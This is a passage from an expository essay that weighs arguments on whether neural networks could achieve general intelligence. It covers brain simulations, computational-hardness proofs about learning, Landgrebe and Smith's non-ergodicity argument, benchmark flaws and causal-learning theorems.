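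In September 2025 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented larger spiking networks called SpikingBrain, including a language model with 7 billion weights. It performed about as well as comparable open models while roughly 69 percent of its signals were inactive. The researchers had converted it from an ordinary transformer and trained it further, so its abilities came largely from conventional training. This is evidence that spikes can carry what an ordinary network has learned, and perhaps save energy, but not that they produce better learning. Spiking networks are also artificial neural networks, so Overmann's view, if correct, would support the general claim that networks can be intelligent.

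### The simulated fly

A more direct test of the stronger argument is to copy a brain's wiring into a program and see how much of the brain's behaviour the program reproduces. The largest complete example comes from the fruit fly. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned a version of the map into a simulation made of simple spiking units, much like the one above. All the units had the same settings. The number of synapses between two neurons determined the strength of their connection, and the chemical a neuron releases determined whether it excited or inhibited others. They did not train the simulation on any behaviour, but when they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts fired. The simulation also predicted which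 neurons in between were necessary for feeding, and experiments on live flies largely confirmed this.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the connections of the fly's motion-sensing circuits. They trained it to detect movement in videos, using gradient descent to set the values that the brain map does not supply. The activity of its units agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies of flies. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems presented a simulated fly that walked, groomed itself and fed. A model like Shiu's steered the fly, but separate controllers that did not come from the brain map controlled its leg movements.

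For some simple behaviours, these results support the second premise of the stronger argument, because the simulations left out nearly all the chemistry of real neurons and still reproduced the main responses. They give little support beyond that, since Shiu's simulation cannot learn, a fly is not generally intelligent, and the human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. A wiring map may also be insufficient by itself. Biologists have had one since 1986 for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does. The map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly each connection acts or how it changes.

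### The argument from physics

Some defenders leave biology out and argue from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed what is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. It holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every physical system that can be realised with finite means. Landgrebe and Smith set out the resulting argument in three steps before rejecting it:

1. The brain is such a physical system.
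2. Physical laws govern how it changes. In quantum mechanics, the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) turns the state of an isolated system at one moment into its state a time t later.
3. By the principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change as precisely as anyone likes, so nothing in principle prevents a computer from doing what a brain does.

In the formula, H (the Hamiltonian) describes the energy of the system and all the forces inside it, and ħ is a constant of nature. Deutsch specified a quantum computer because an ordinary one can't meet his strict standard. Writing down the state of 300 particles with two possible settings each takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

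Landgrebe and Smith reply first that the principle is a conjecture, and that physics has accurate models mainly of artificial or highly idealised situations. They are right that nobody has proved it, but the argument depends only on the much weaker claim that a computer can reproduce whatever in the brain matters for intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and they object that nobody can obtain a model of the brain's dynamics. They do not claim that the dynamics would be uncomputable if someone knew them.

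Their second reply is that using the formula for one brain would require specifying H and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. This is surely impossible. Quantum mechanics even rules out making an exact copy of an unknown state (the no-cloning theorem). The reply succeeds as an objection to duplicating a particular person's brain particle by particle.

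An intelligent system doesn't have to duplicate any particular brain, though. No two people have the same brain, and the particles in each brain change with every breath, yet people remain intelligent. A genome of at most 750 megabytes, a living cell to read it and an ordinary childhood are enough to produce an intelligent person, so the recipe for a system that becomes intelligent must be vastly shorter than a description of its final state. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, also by Byrnes, describes understanding the brain well enough to build something like it as "dramatically easier" than understanding it completely. It compares the easier task to knowing how to train a convolutional network, which engineers routinely do without knowing what each weight does.

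Landgrebe and Smith reply that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to work, citing the way intoxication and brain disease impair it. Those cases show that some changes do harm, but others, even drastic ones, do surprisingly little. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's cerebral cortex to stop severe epilepsy. In 2019 Dorit Kliemann and colleagues examined six adults who had had this operation as children, and all six had largely intact language and functioned well. They were chosen partly because they had done well, and many other patients have lasting disabilities. Still, six people are enough to refute the claim that intelligence needs every part of the brain. We need experiments to find out how much a simplified model can leave out, because we can't infer it from the number of particles in a brain.

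Landgrebe and Smith's third reply is that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events and would not predict an open environment. But a person's life is also a single course of events, and people cope with open environments without predicting them in full. An exact simulation with the same senses and limbs should cope equally well. Whether a network could learn to do so from past data is a separate question, which they address in an argument about systems whose past is a poor guide to their future.

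The counter-reply removes their objection but doesn't show how to build an intelligent network. In the O'Reilly interview *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI*, Hinton recalled that AI researchers used to mock brain-inspired work by saying that "you don't look at a bumblebee to design a 747". He answered that the inspiration had proved extremely relevant. The analogy also favours machines that differ from brains, since a 747 flies without flapping its wings. But the bumblebee proved only that flight was possible, and engineers needed other evidence that metal wings and engines would work.

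### Which networks the argument covers

The argument from the brain is a good answer to people who say that no neural network can have general intelligence, because none of the known differences between brains and artificial networks has turned out to be something that only living tissue can do. The argument doesn't support transformers, text or gradient descent in particular. Byrnes, one of its clearest advocates, expects LLMs to stop improving before they become truly dangerous and a different, brain-like kind of AI to follow, according to Shapira in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*.

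The brain is an especially poor precedent for a system that only processes language. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* points out that people who lose their speech after a stroke may still be able to do sums, play chess and compose music. Human intelligence evidently involves more than language processing. A machine might still acquire the same abilities from text alone, but the brain did not acquire them that way.

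## Whether general intelligence is too hard to learn

A network with the right weights can exist even if nobody has a practical way to find them. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant that a program with human-like intelligence exists and may even run quickly. But they claim to have proved that no learning method, present or future, can find such a program from data about human behaviour in a realistic amount of time.

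### Easy to check, hard to solve

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the computing time grows with the size of the input, n. They call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². They call it intractable if every method takes longer than polynomial time, for example 2ⁿ steps. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

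The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In sudoku, for example, a finished grid is easy to check but may take many attempts to find (Quanta Magazine, 2023). A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for solving every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This would follow from P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved.

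Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no clique sits entirely at one table. Checking a seating plan is quick, but there are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to divide 100 guests. This is the Set-Splitting problem, which is NP-complete, though particular cases can be easy. If every clique has two members, the host can seat one guest, put that guest's partners at the other table, put their partners at the first, and so on. This soon produces either a plan or a contradiction.

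To show that a new problem is NP-hard, researchers use a reduction. They prove that a fast method for the new problem would also quickly solve a problem already known to be NP-hard.

### Training three units

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest used the seating problem to show that even a tiny network can be hard to train. Their network has n binary inputs, two hidden threshold units and one threshold output unit. The training problem is to decide whether some choice of weights and thresholds gives the right output for every training example.

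Take three guests, with guests 1 and 2 in one clique and guests 2 and 3 in another. Each input represents a guest, and the reduction creates these examples:

- The empty list, (0, 0, 0), must give 1.
- Each guest alone, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1), must give 0.
- Each clique, (1, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1), must give 1.

Assume for now that the output unit outputs 1 only when both hidden units do. A good seating plan then provides the weights. Suppose guests 1 and 3 sit at the first table and guest 2 sits at the second. Let the first hidden unit output 1 when −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ > −½, and the second when 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ > −½. The first unit outputs 0 for guest 1 or guest 3 alone, the second outputs 0 for guest 2 alone, and both output 1 for the empty list and the two cliques.

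Weights that work also provide a seating plan. For each guest alone, at least one hidden unit must output 0, so the host puts the guest at that unit's table. Suppose a whole clique ended up at one table. That table's unit outputs 1 for the empty list, so its threshold is negative. It outputs 0 for each member of the clique alone, so each member's weight is no higher than that threshold. The sum of these weights is lower still, so the unit would also output 0 for the whole clique. But the clique must give 1, so no clique can sit at one table.

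Blum and Rivest added six examples, on three extra inputs, to rule out other ways of combining the hidden units. A fast training method that always found working weights when they existed would therefore solve Set-Splitting quickly. DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, extended the hardness result to a three-unit network whose output function has no jumps, though they noted that training takes polynomial time if the number of inputs is fixed. Finding the best weights for a two-layer network is probably harder than any problem in NP, according to Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is existsR-Complete*.

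These results are about the worst case, as Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar stress in discussing Blum and Rivest. Any fast training method will fail on some sets of examples, but these may look nothing like photographs or speech. Data with a clear structure can be easy to learn. For example, suppose one threshold unit can separate two kinds of points with a gap of at least γ on either side of the boundary, and no point is further than R from the origin. Rosenblatt's learning rule for the perceptron then makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes. With R = 10 and γ = 0.5, that is at most 400 mistakes, no matter how many inputs or examples there are.

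Changing the network can also make a hard training problem easy. Blum and Rivest found that training a version of their network whose output unit computes exclusive-or is NP-complete if the inputs can take three values. But a single threshold unit that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can classify any examples that this version can, and training it takes only polynomial time. With 100 inputs, there are about 5,000 of these products. Blum and Rivest concluded that engineers need to choose a suitable network and way to present the data, not that training is hopeless.

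Symbolic rules can be just as hard to learn. In 1987, Michael Kearns and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete to find a short rule of the form "A and B, or C and D" that fits a set of examples. Blum and Rivest took the idea of using Set-Splitting from them.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is much broader. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as time allows. Each example pairs a situation s, described in at most n bits, with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia can use any learning method. The task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

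Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that a person might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 over some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². If a person might show 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours, guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program needs to succeed only 1.01 percent of the time. The learning method can also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success does not shrink too fast as n grows.

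The theorem holds for programs in any language that can express simple networks, logical circuits or machines with finite memory, so it is not a reason to prefer symbolic programs to neural networks.

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer can draw strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and one of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases could hardly be more different. The reduction has five steps:

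1. Suppose that a fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give M the labelled strings, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program that M produces on new strings.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program. If M succeeds in 1 percent of runs, 500 runs have a 99.3 percent chance of at least one success.
5. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

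This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time, with a small probability of error. M therefore cannot exist if no fast randomized method can solve NP-hard problems. Computer scientists write this assumption as NP ⊄ BPP, where BPP is the class of problems that such methods can solve with a small chance of error. Most computer scientists believe the assumption, but like P ≠ NP, it is unproven.

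### Human behaviour or any behaviour

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the flaw is in step 2. M is supposed to learn human behaviour, but the labelled strings do not come from people, so a method that learns how people behave might fail on them without contradiction.

The proof works only if M is required to learn from every distribution that a program can sample in polynomial time, where a distribution specifies how likely each example is. No fast method can do this under the usual assumptions, but computer scientists have known roughly as much since the 1980s, and the theorem does not show that the distribution of human behaviour is one of the hard ones. Similarly, the host cannot conclude from the NP-completeness of Set-Splitting that a particular party will be hard to seat, because every clique might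 be a couple, and couples are easy to split between two tables.

Guerzhoy says cryptographic hash functions can generate distributions that are easy to sample but hard to learn. These functions scramble their input so that nobody can practically work backwards, and people design them to have no structure that a learner could use. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) observes that AI has brought most of the benefits people expected from P = NP while codes remain unbroken. We should expect this if many useful problems have structure that codes lack.

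Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out too much. Every step stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of pictures. But a convolutional network learned to label those photographs well in 2012. A defender could reply that ImageNet has a limited size, while the theorem is about what happens as n grows. This reply doesn't apply to Guerzhoy's other example. A program can easily learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, however large the picture is, but the same proof would imply that learning this is intractable too.

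Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, although Guerzhoy's paper has since appeared in the same journal as theirs. They began to answer the objection in their original paper, where they argue that real engineers have worse data than Ingenia, so the real problem must be at least as hard as hers. Guerzhoy answers that they made Ingenia's problem easier in some ways but harder in another, because her method has to handle every distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues also stress that the distribution isn't completely arbitrary, since a program must be able to sample it quickly. But this excludes very little, because a program can quickly produce, for example, strings that break every rule of grammar.

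They also conclude that today's AI systems cannot do even slightly better than chance. This is hard to reconcile with the performance of language models, whose first training task is a small version of Ingenia's. The situation is the text so far, and the behaviour is the next token that a person wrote. If 10 out of 50,000 tokens would be plausible, a random guess picks one of them about once in 5,000 attempts, and language models do far better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the systems will fail as situations become more complex. But an NP-hardness result does not specify the size at which a problem becomes unmanageable, and the situations people face are limited in size.

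### What a valid proof would need

A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, and nobody has one. A critic might argue that the proof can do without one because people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results are hard to learn. Guerzhoy replies that people cannot do this in their heads, because their working memory is too small. They use pen and paper, and if the data include what they write down, learning may become much easier.

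If the data leave out the intermediate steps, the task can become impossible for uninteresting reasons. Suppose someone encrypts each message with a secret random key that is as long as the message and never reused. No person or machine can predict the encrypted text without the key, so this failure would not distinguish machines from people.

A proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some answers over others that fit the data equally well. Convolutional networks, for example, use the same weights across a whole picture, so what they learn about a cat in one corner helps them recognise a cat in another. Even if a blind search for human-like behaviour takes far too long, a learner with the right bias might find it quickly. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever discover the right bias for general intelligence. He claims only that the proof that human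 behaviour is unlearnable fails, not that he has proved it learnable.

### No free lunch

The best-known theorem about inductive bias is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published for learning from examples in 1996. It shows that if every possible rule for the data is equally likely, all learners do equally well on average on cases they have not seen.

Suppose a lamp has been off, on, off and on over the past four days. One learner predicts that the pattern will continue, and another predicts that it will reverse. The table shows how many predictions each learner gets right over the next two days.

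| What the lamp does | First learner: off, on | Second learner: on, off |
|---|---|---|
| Off, off | 1 | 1 |
| Off, on | 2 | 0 |
| On, off | 0 | 2 |
| On, on | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The learner that noticed the pattern has no advantage, because the average gives all four futures equal weight whatever happened before. But if the lamp is on a timer, the first learner gets both days right.

Treating all rules as equally likely means assuming a world with almost no patterns. There are 2^1,048,576 ways to assign a yes or no to every string of 20 bits, but fewer than 2^1,001 programs of up to 1,000 bits. Nearly all the assignments are therefore arbitrary lists with no short description. Nobody needs to learn those, so a learner can do badly on them and still do well on everything people care about. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence gives simple environments more weight for a similar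 reason, and some agents are therefore better than others under their formula.

The theorem rules out a learner that is best at everything whatever the world is like. This applies to every learner, including neural networks, programs that search for logical rules, and people. General intelligence under the definitions in use does not require such a learner, since people are not best at everything either.

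### Children and evolution

Children are a good test of these arguments because they learn human behaviour partly by observing it. If no method could do this in a feasible time, children couldn't either. Van Rooij and colleagues claim only that producing a system that thinks like a human is intractable, and allow that the thinking itself may be fast. But a child's development also produces such a system, in about twenty years.

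A critic can point out that children begin with structure from their genes, which Ingenia lacks. This explains well why children succeed, but it weakens the theorem's intended conclusion, because innate structure is an inductive bias and Ingenia may use any method, including one with that bias built in. To defend the conclusion, the critic would have to argue that engineers cannot find that bias.

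Children can learn despite Blum and Rivest's result, because a brain does not have to find perfect weights for a fixed three-unit network. Blum and Rivest would presumably say of brains what they said of networks, that another design may make the same task easy. Children's learning is also consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, since they grow up in a world with regularities. In Wolpert's analysis, a learner's success depends on how well its assumptions match the world.

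Evolution found children's innate biases without examples of human behaviour to learn from. Guerzhoy (2026) uses this in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* to argue that anyone who thinks physical processes produced human language users, and that producing them is intractable if P ≠ NP, must accept either that P = NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. In the second case, we would observe the unlikely event because only planets where it happened have anyone to observe it. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP.

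A third possibility is that human intelligence is a single target of fixed size, which evolution may have needed a very long search to reach. A search of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second about 40,000 years. The Earth has something like 10³⁰ microbes, and evolution has had about 4 billion years to search. Its success therefore doesn't prove that a laboratory can do the same in a few decades, though engineers, unlike evolution, can study the result. Van Rooij and colleagues cannot easily treat evolution as exempt from such limits, because three of them argued in a 2020 paper with Mark Blokpoel that evolving good mental shortcuts can be intractable too.

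Some authors accept that their hardness argument also applies to people. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argue that finding proofs is inherently hard for any computing system, so machines will struggle with unsolved problems in mathematics much as people do. The AI successes they examined used brute-force search to settle logically simple statements, such as the claim that an object with certain properties exists. An AI proof of a logically more complex statement, such as the Riemann Hypothesis, would break that pattern but would not refute their general argument, since a problem can be intractable in general even if many cases of it are solved. But mathematicians settle open questions despite this difficulty, so that difficulty is no reason to think that machines must do worse than people.

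## Whether learning can cope with a changing world

A learner can only learn from the past, and the future may be different. Landgrebe and Smith think that this makes general intelligence impossible for every machine, whether it uses neural networks, symbols or both. Their case began with conversation. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019), they argued that no mathematical model can capture how people behave in a dialogue, and that a machine without such a model cannot have general intelligence. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022) extended this to the whole human brain, and the second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the same core argument. Their paper of October 2026 adds a formal argument about learning, which runs roughly as follows:

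1. Human intelligence is the product of complex systems, namely the human organism and its natural and social surroundings.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, so averages taken from their past can mislead about their future.
3. The guarantees of machine learning assume that all data come from one fixed distribution, and data from a non-ergodic system do not.
4. Therefore no machine can learn an adequate model of human intelligence or of the world it deals with.
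5. AGI would need such a model, so AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems from complicated ones by seven properties. Complex systems evolve, contain parts that interact in different ways, involve several physical forces at once, are non-ergodic, run on a supply of energy, depend on context, and are chaotic. On their account, a nuclear reactor is only complicated while it is working, but becomes complex if it gets out of control.

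### Two kinds of average

Someone who rolls one die a thousand times will get an average close to 3.5, and so will someone who rolls a thousand dice once. Ergodicity is this agreement between an average over time and an average over possibilities. For a quantity X that takes the value X_t at time t, it requires that

(1/T) Σ X_t → E[X] as T grows

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T. The left side is the average over time in a single history, and E[X] is the average over all possible histories, weighted by their probability. If the two differ, or the average over time never settles, the process is non-ergodic.

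Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so average wealth across all players grows by 5 percent a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Their wealth is therefore multiplied by about √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5 percent. If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. A few very lucky players account for nearly all of the average, and only about 14 percent of players end up with more than they started with.

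### Non-ergodic and easy to learn

The gamble is an awkward example for Landgrebe and Smith, because its rule is trivial to learn. The whole rule is that there are two multipliers, each applied about half the time, and a program can learn this from data on a thousand rounds. It can also use the rule to choose a stake, if players are allowed to stake just part of their wealth. Staking a quarter multiplies the total by 1.125 or 0.9, and a typical player then gains about 0.6 percent a round.

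Landgrebe and Smith reply that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity (recurrent patterns). But then the obstacle is the lack of regularity, and a system can be non-ergodic without lacking regularity. The reply also conflicts with their earlier answer to critics in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis*, where Landgrebe and Smith (2024) wrote that even one of the seven properties makes a system complex, and that nobody can adequately model a complex system. By that rule the gamble is complex and nobody can adequately model it, yet one sentence describes it completely.

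Real complex systems must have some recurrent patterns. Cups fall when people drop them, dogs bark at strangers, and shops close at night. Without such patterns, neither people nor machines could learn from experience.

### Whether the distribution has to change

The third premise concerns two quantities. The empirical risk of a model f is its average loss on n known examples, and the true risk is its expected loss on new ones:

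R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from a distribution D

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ the right answer and ℓ the loss. Suppose ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. If a network mislabels 20 of 1,000 pictures it did not train on, its empirical risk is 2 percent. If future pictures come from the same distribution, the true risk is probably between 1 and 3 percent. If they come from a different distribution, the 2 percent alone gives no guarantee about the true risk, as Landgrebe and Smith point out.

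But a process can be non-ergodic without its distribution changing over time. Suppose a drawer holds two coins, one that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that lands heads 10 percent of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic because the share of heads over time approaches either 90 or 10 percent, while the average across both coins is 50 percent. Yet the thousandth toss follows the same probabilities as the first, and a learner that sees ten tosses can almost always tell which coin was picked.

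A distribution can also shift in an ergodic process. Weather could be ergodic over thousands of years, and a network trained only on winters would still do badly in summer. The difficulty for a learner depends on how much the new data differ from the old, which ergodicity doesn't measure. Landgrebe and Smith would do better to claim directly that the world keeps producing situations for which training data cannot prepare a machine. This worry is serious, as shown by the video generators that made errors ten times as large outside their training range. But it concerns how well particular systems generalise, which researchers can measure.

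### A missing guarantee is not a failure

A program that has learned to add will add numbers it has never seen, even when they fall outside its training distribution and the standard guarantee doesn't cover them. So even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that this guarantee fails, the learner may still succeed.

Weaker guarantees also remain. Let D₀ be the training distribution and D₁ the new one. For losses between 0 and 1,

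R₁(f) ≤ R₀(f) + d(D₀, D₁)

where R₀ and R₁ are the true risks under the two distributions, and d is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. If the old risk is 2 percent and d is 0.05, the new risk is at most 7 percent. In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved sharper versions that count only the differences relevant to the kind of model in use. If the new situation is entirely different, d is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

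Some learning methods need no assumption about a distribution at all. Suppose a program has N advisers and in each round follows one of them at random. It trusts an adviser less after each mistake, by multiplying the chance of choosing that adviser by a fixed fraction. Over T rounds, with a suitable fraction, its expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best single adviser by at most

√((T/2) ln N)

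With 10 advisers and 10,000 rounds, that is about 107 extra mistakes, or roughly 1 percent of rounds. This holds for any sequence of events, even one an opponent chose in advance to cause trouble. The third premise is therefore false as a general statement about learning theory. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that in an open world all ten advisers may be bad, and no theorem rules that out. But they would have to show this for the tasks that matter, and it doesn't follow from non-ergodicity.

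Weather is a standard example of a complex system, and neural networks have learned to forecast it. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented GraphCast, a network trained on weather from 1979 to 2017. When forecasting 2018 weather up to ten days ahead, it beat the leading conventional system on about 90 percent of the measures they used. Neither networks nor people can forecast the weather on a particular afternoon a year ahead. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems exist, and count LLMs among them, but deny only that anyone can model a complex system's total behaviour.

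### How people cope

If general intelligence needs a model that nobody can have, people should lack it too. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is intelligence. They follow the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that an organism behaves intelligently when it suddenly, and without trial and error, responds appropriately to a situation new to it and its species. This describes the ability without explaining it. In their 2024 reply, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that humans evolved to cope with constant change, and admitted that nobody understands how even a parrot does so.

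Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the book's first edition, saw a dilemma here. If coping with a hurricane means acting as well as someone with an adequate model of it, then people do not cope with hurricanes. If it means getting by with rough and often mistaken approximations, then people do cope, but a machine could use such approximations too. He added that computer models, despite their faults, are the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes.

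Landgrebe and Smith responded in 2024 that the argument Simon attacked was his own reconstruction and did not appear in their book. But they argue in their 2026 paper that machines cannot obtain the models they would need in open-ended, non-ergodic environments, which is very close to what Simon criticised. Their definition of AGI also makes his second option hard to avoid. They count a machine as an AGI if it copes with problems in the human world about as adequately as people do, so a machine that coped with hurricanes as imperfectly as people do would qualify.

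Landgrebe and Smith's remaining defence is that the brain copes because it is a complex system, and that engineers cannot build such a system without a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. But an intelligent machine doesn't have to duplicate any particular brain. Simon compares it to a computer model that produces realistic hurricanes without predicting where a particular one will reach land. He also doubts that computers lack the seven properties of complex systems. For example, gradient descent can get stuck in one region of possible weights during training and never visit the rest, which makes it non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a program whose output resembles a complex system's is not itself a complex system. That may be true, but a definition of intelligence based only on how well the machine copes doesn't require the machine to be a complex system.

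Landgrebe and Smith's own example also contradicts their claim that engineers need a predictive model. They wrote in 2024 that a technical device can meet given requirements only if a mathematical model predicts its behaviour. A few pages later they said that no such model exists for car tyre friction, and that engineers can test machines without one. Developers build neural networks in much the same way, by training them and then testing what they do.

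It is also unclear in what sense the thesis is mathematical. In 2022 Landgrebe and Smith compared it to the proof that no program can decide for every program whether it will halt, which rules out every possible method. In 2024, though, they attributed the limit to the "almost certainly biological" foundations of human mathematical skill, which is a conjecture about people. William Rapaport objected in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) that they had shown at most a practical impossibility with current mathematics, and that an imperfect emulation of the mind might be enough. Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had never required perfection, and that nobody knows how to emulate the mind at any level of exactness.

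### What flawed tests can and cannot show

The other half of the 2026 paper is about benchmarks, the standard tests on which LLMs have improved quickly. One of these, SWE-bench Verified, uses real programming problems, and leading models were scoring around 80 percent on it. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its results. OpenAI staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leaked solutions raise a model's score, while faulty tests lower it.

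Landgrebe and Smith say that flawed benchmarks do not prove their thesis, because the thesis covers every possible machine and the flaws affect particular tests. They also grant that models continue to improve, though more modestly, on tests designed to keep the answers out of the training data.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that continually renewed tests will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost any long question is a new sequence and LLMs answer such questions every day. They may instead mean that machines will fail at problems unlike those they trained on. The open mathematical problems that AI systems solved in late 2026 count against that too, because nobody had written down the solutions. But mathematics doesn't change while a machine works on it, so these results are weaker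 evidence about a changing world. Their 2022 book also fits poorly with later events. Its chapter on language has a section called "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail", and ChatGPT appeared three months after the book. Landgrebe and Smith maintain that ChatGPT changes nothing, because it does not understand what it writes.

### From data to causes

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, has a related objection to learning from data. A system that fits data learns which things occur together, and that does not tell it what would happen if someone intervened. Pearl distinguishes three levels of question:

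- **Seeing.** How likely is Y among cases where X happens? This is P(Y | X).
- **Doing.** How likely is Y if someone makes X happen? This is P(Y | do(X)).
- **Imagining.** X and Y both happened. Would Y have happened without X?

Suppose a survey asks 100 people whether they exercise and whether they sleep well.

| | Sleep well | Sleep badly |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 40 | 10 |
| Do not exercise | 10 | 40 |

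In one model, exercise affects sleep. Half of the people exercise, and 80 percent of them sleep well, compared with 20 percent of the others. In a second model, sleep affects exercise. Half of the people sleep well, and 80 percent of them exercise, compared with 20 percent of the others. Both models produce the same survey results, so no amount of survey data can show which is right. But if a doctor made everyone exercise, 80 percent would sleep well according to the first model and only 50 percent according to the second.

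An experiment would answer that question but might not answer the third kind. Suppose it shows that 80 percent of people sleep well if they exercise and 20 percent if they don't. This could be because exercise helps 60 percent of people, while 20 percent always sleep well and 20 percent never do. It could also be because 80 percent sleep well only if they exercise and the other 20 percent only if they don't. Of the people who exercised and slept well, 75 percent would have slept badly without exercise in the first case, and all of them in the second.

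The mathematics is sound, but it applies to every learner that only observes, whether a neural network, a symbolic program or a person reading the survey. At the second level, it doesn't apply to a network that can run its own experiments, as coding agents do. Both machines and people need assumptions that go beyond the data to answer questions about what would have happened.

### What a robust agent must have learned

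Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that adapts well enough to new situations must have learned a causal model, whatever its design or training. The success of networks that adapt without an explicit causal model therefore doesn't show that causes don't matter.

In their setting, an agent receives a payoff that depends on its decision and the state of its environment. Somebody changes the environment, for instance by fixing the value of one variable, and tells the agent what changed. The agent's regret δ is the difference between the best possible expected payoff and its own. If δ is zero for every such change and every random mixture of them, then in almost all environments the agent's decisions determine the complete causal model of everything that affects the payoff. If δ is small, they determine an approximate model, with errors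 roughly proportional to δ.

The sleep example shows the idea behind the proof. An agent must bet on whether a person will sleep well, without seeing whether the person exercises. The experimenter makes the person exercise with probability p and otherwise keeps them awake. Someone made to exercise sleeps well with probability q, so the overall probability of sleeping well is pq. A perfect agent switches its bet to "well" when pq passes one half. If it switches at p = 0.625, then q = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, so an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour that exercise improves sleep. If exercise had no effect, q would be 0.5, and the agent would have no reason to switch before p = 1. Repeating this with other changes reveals the rest of the model.

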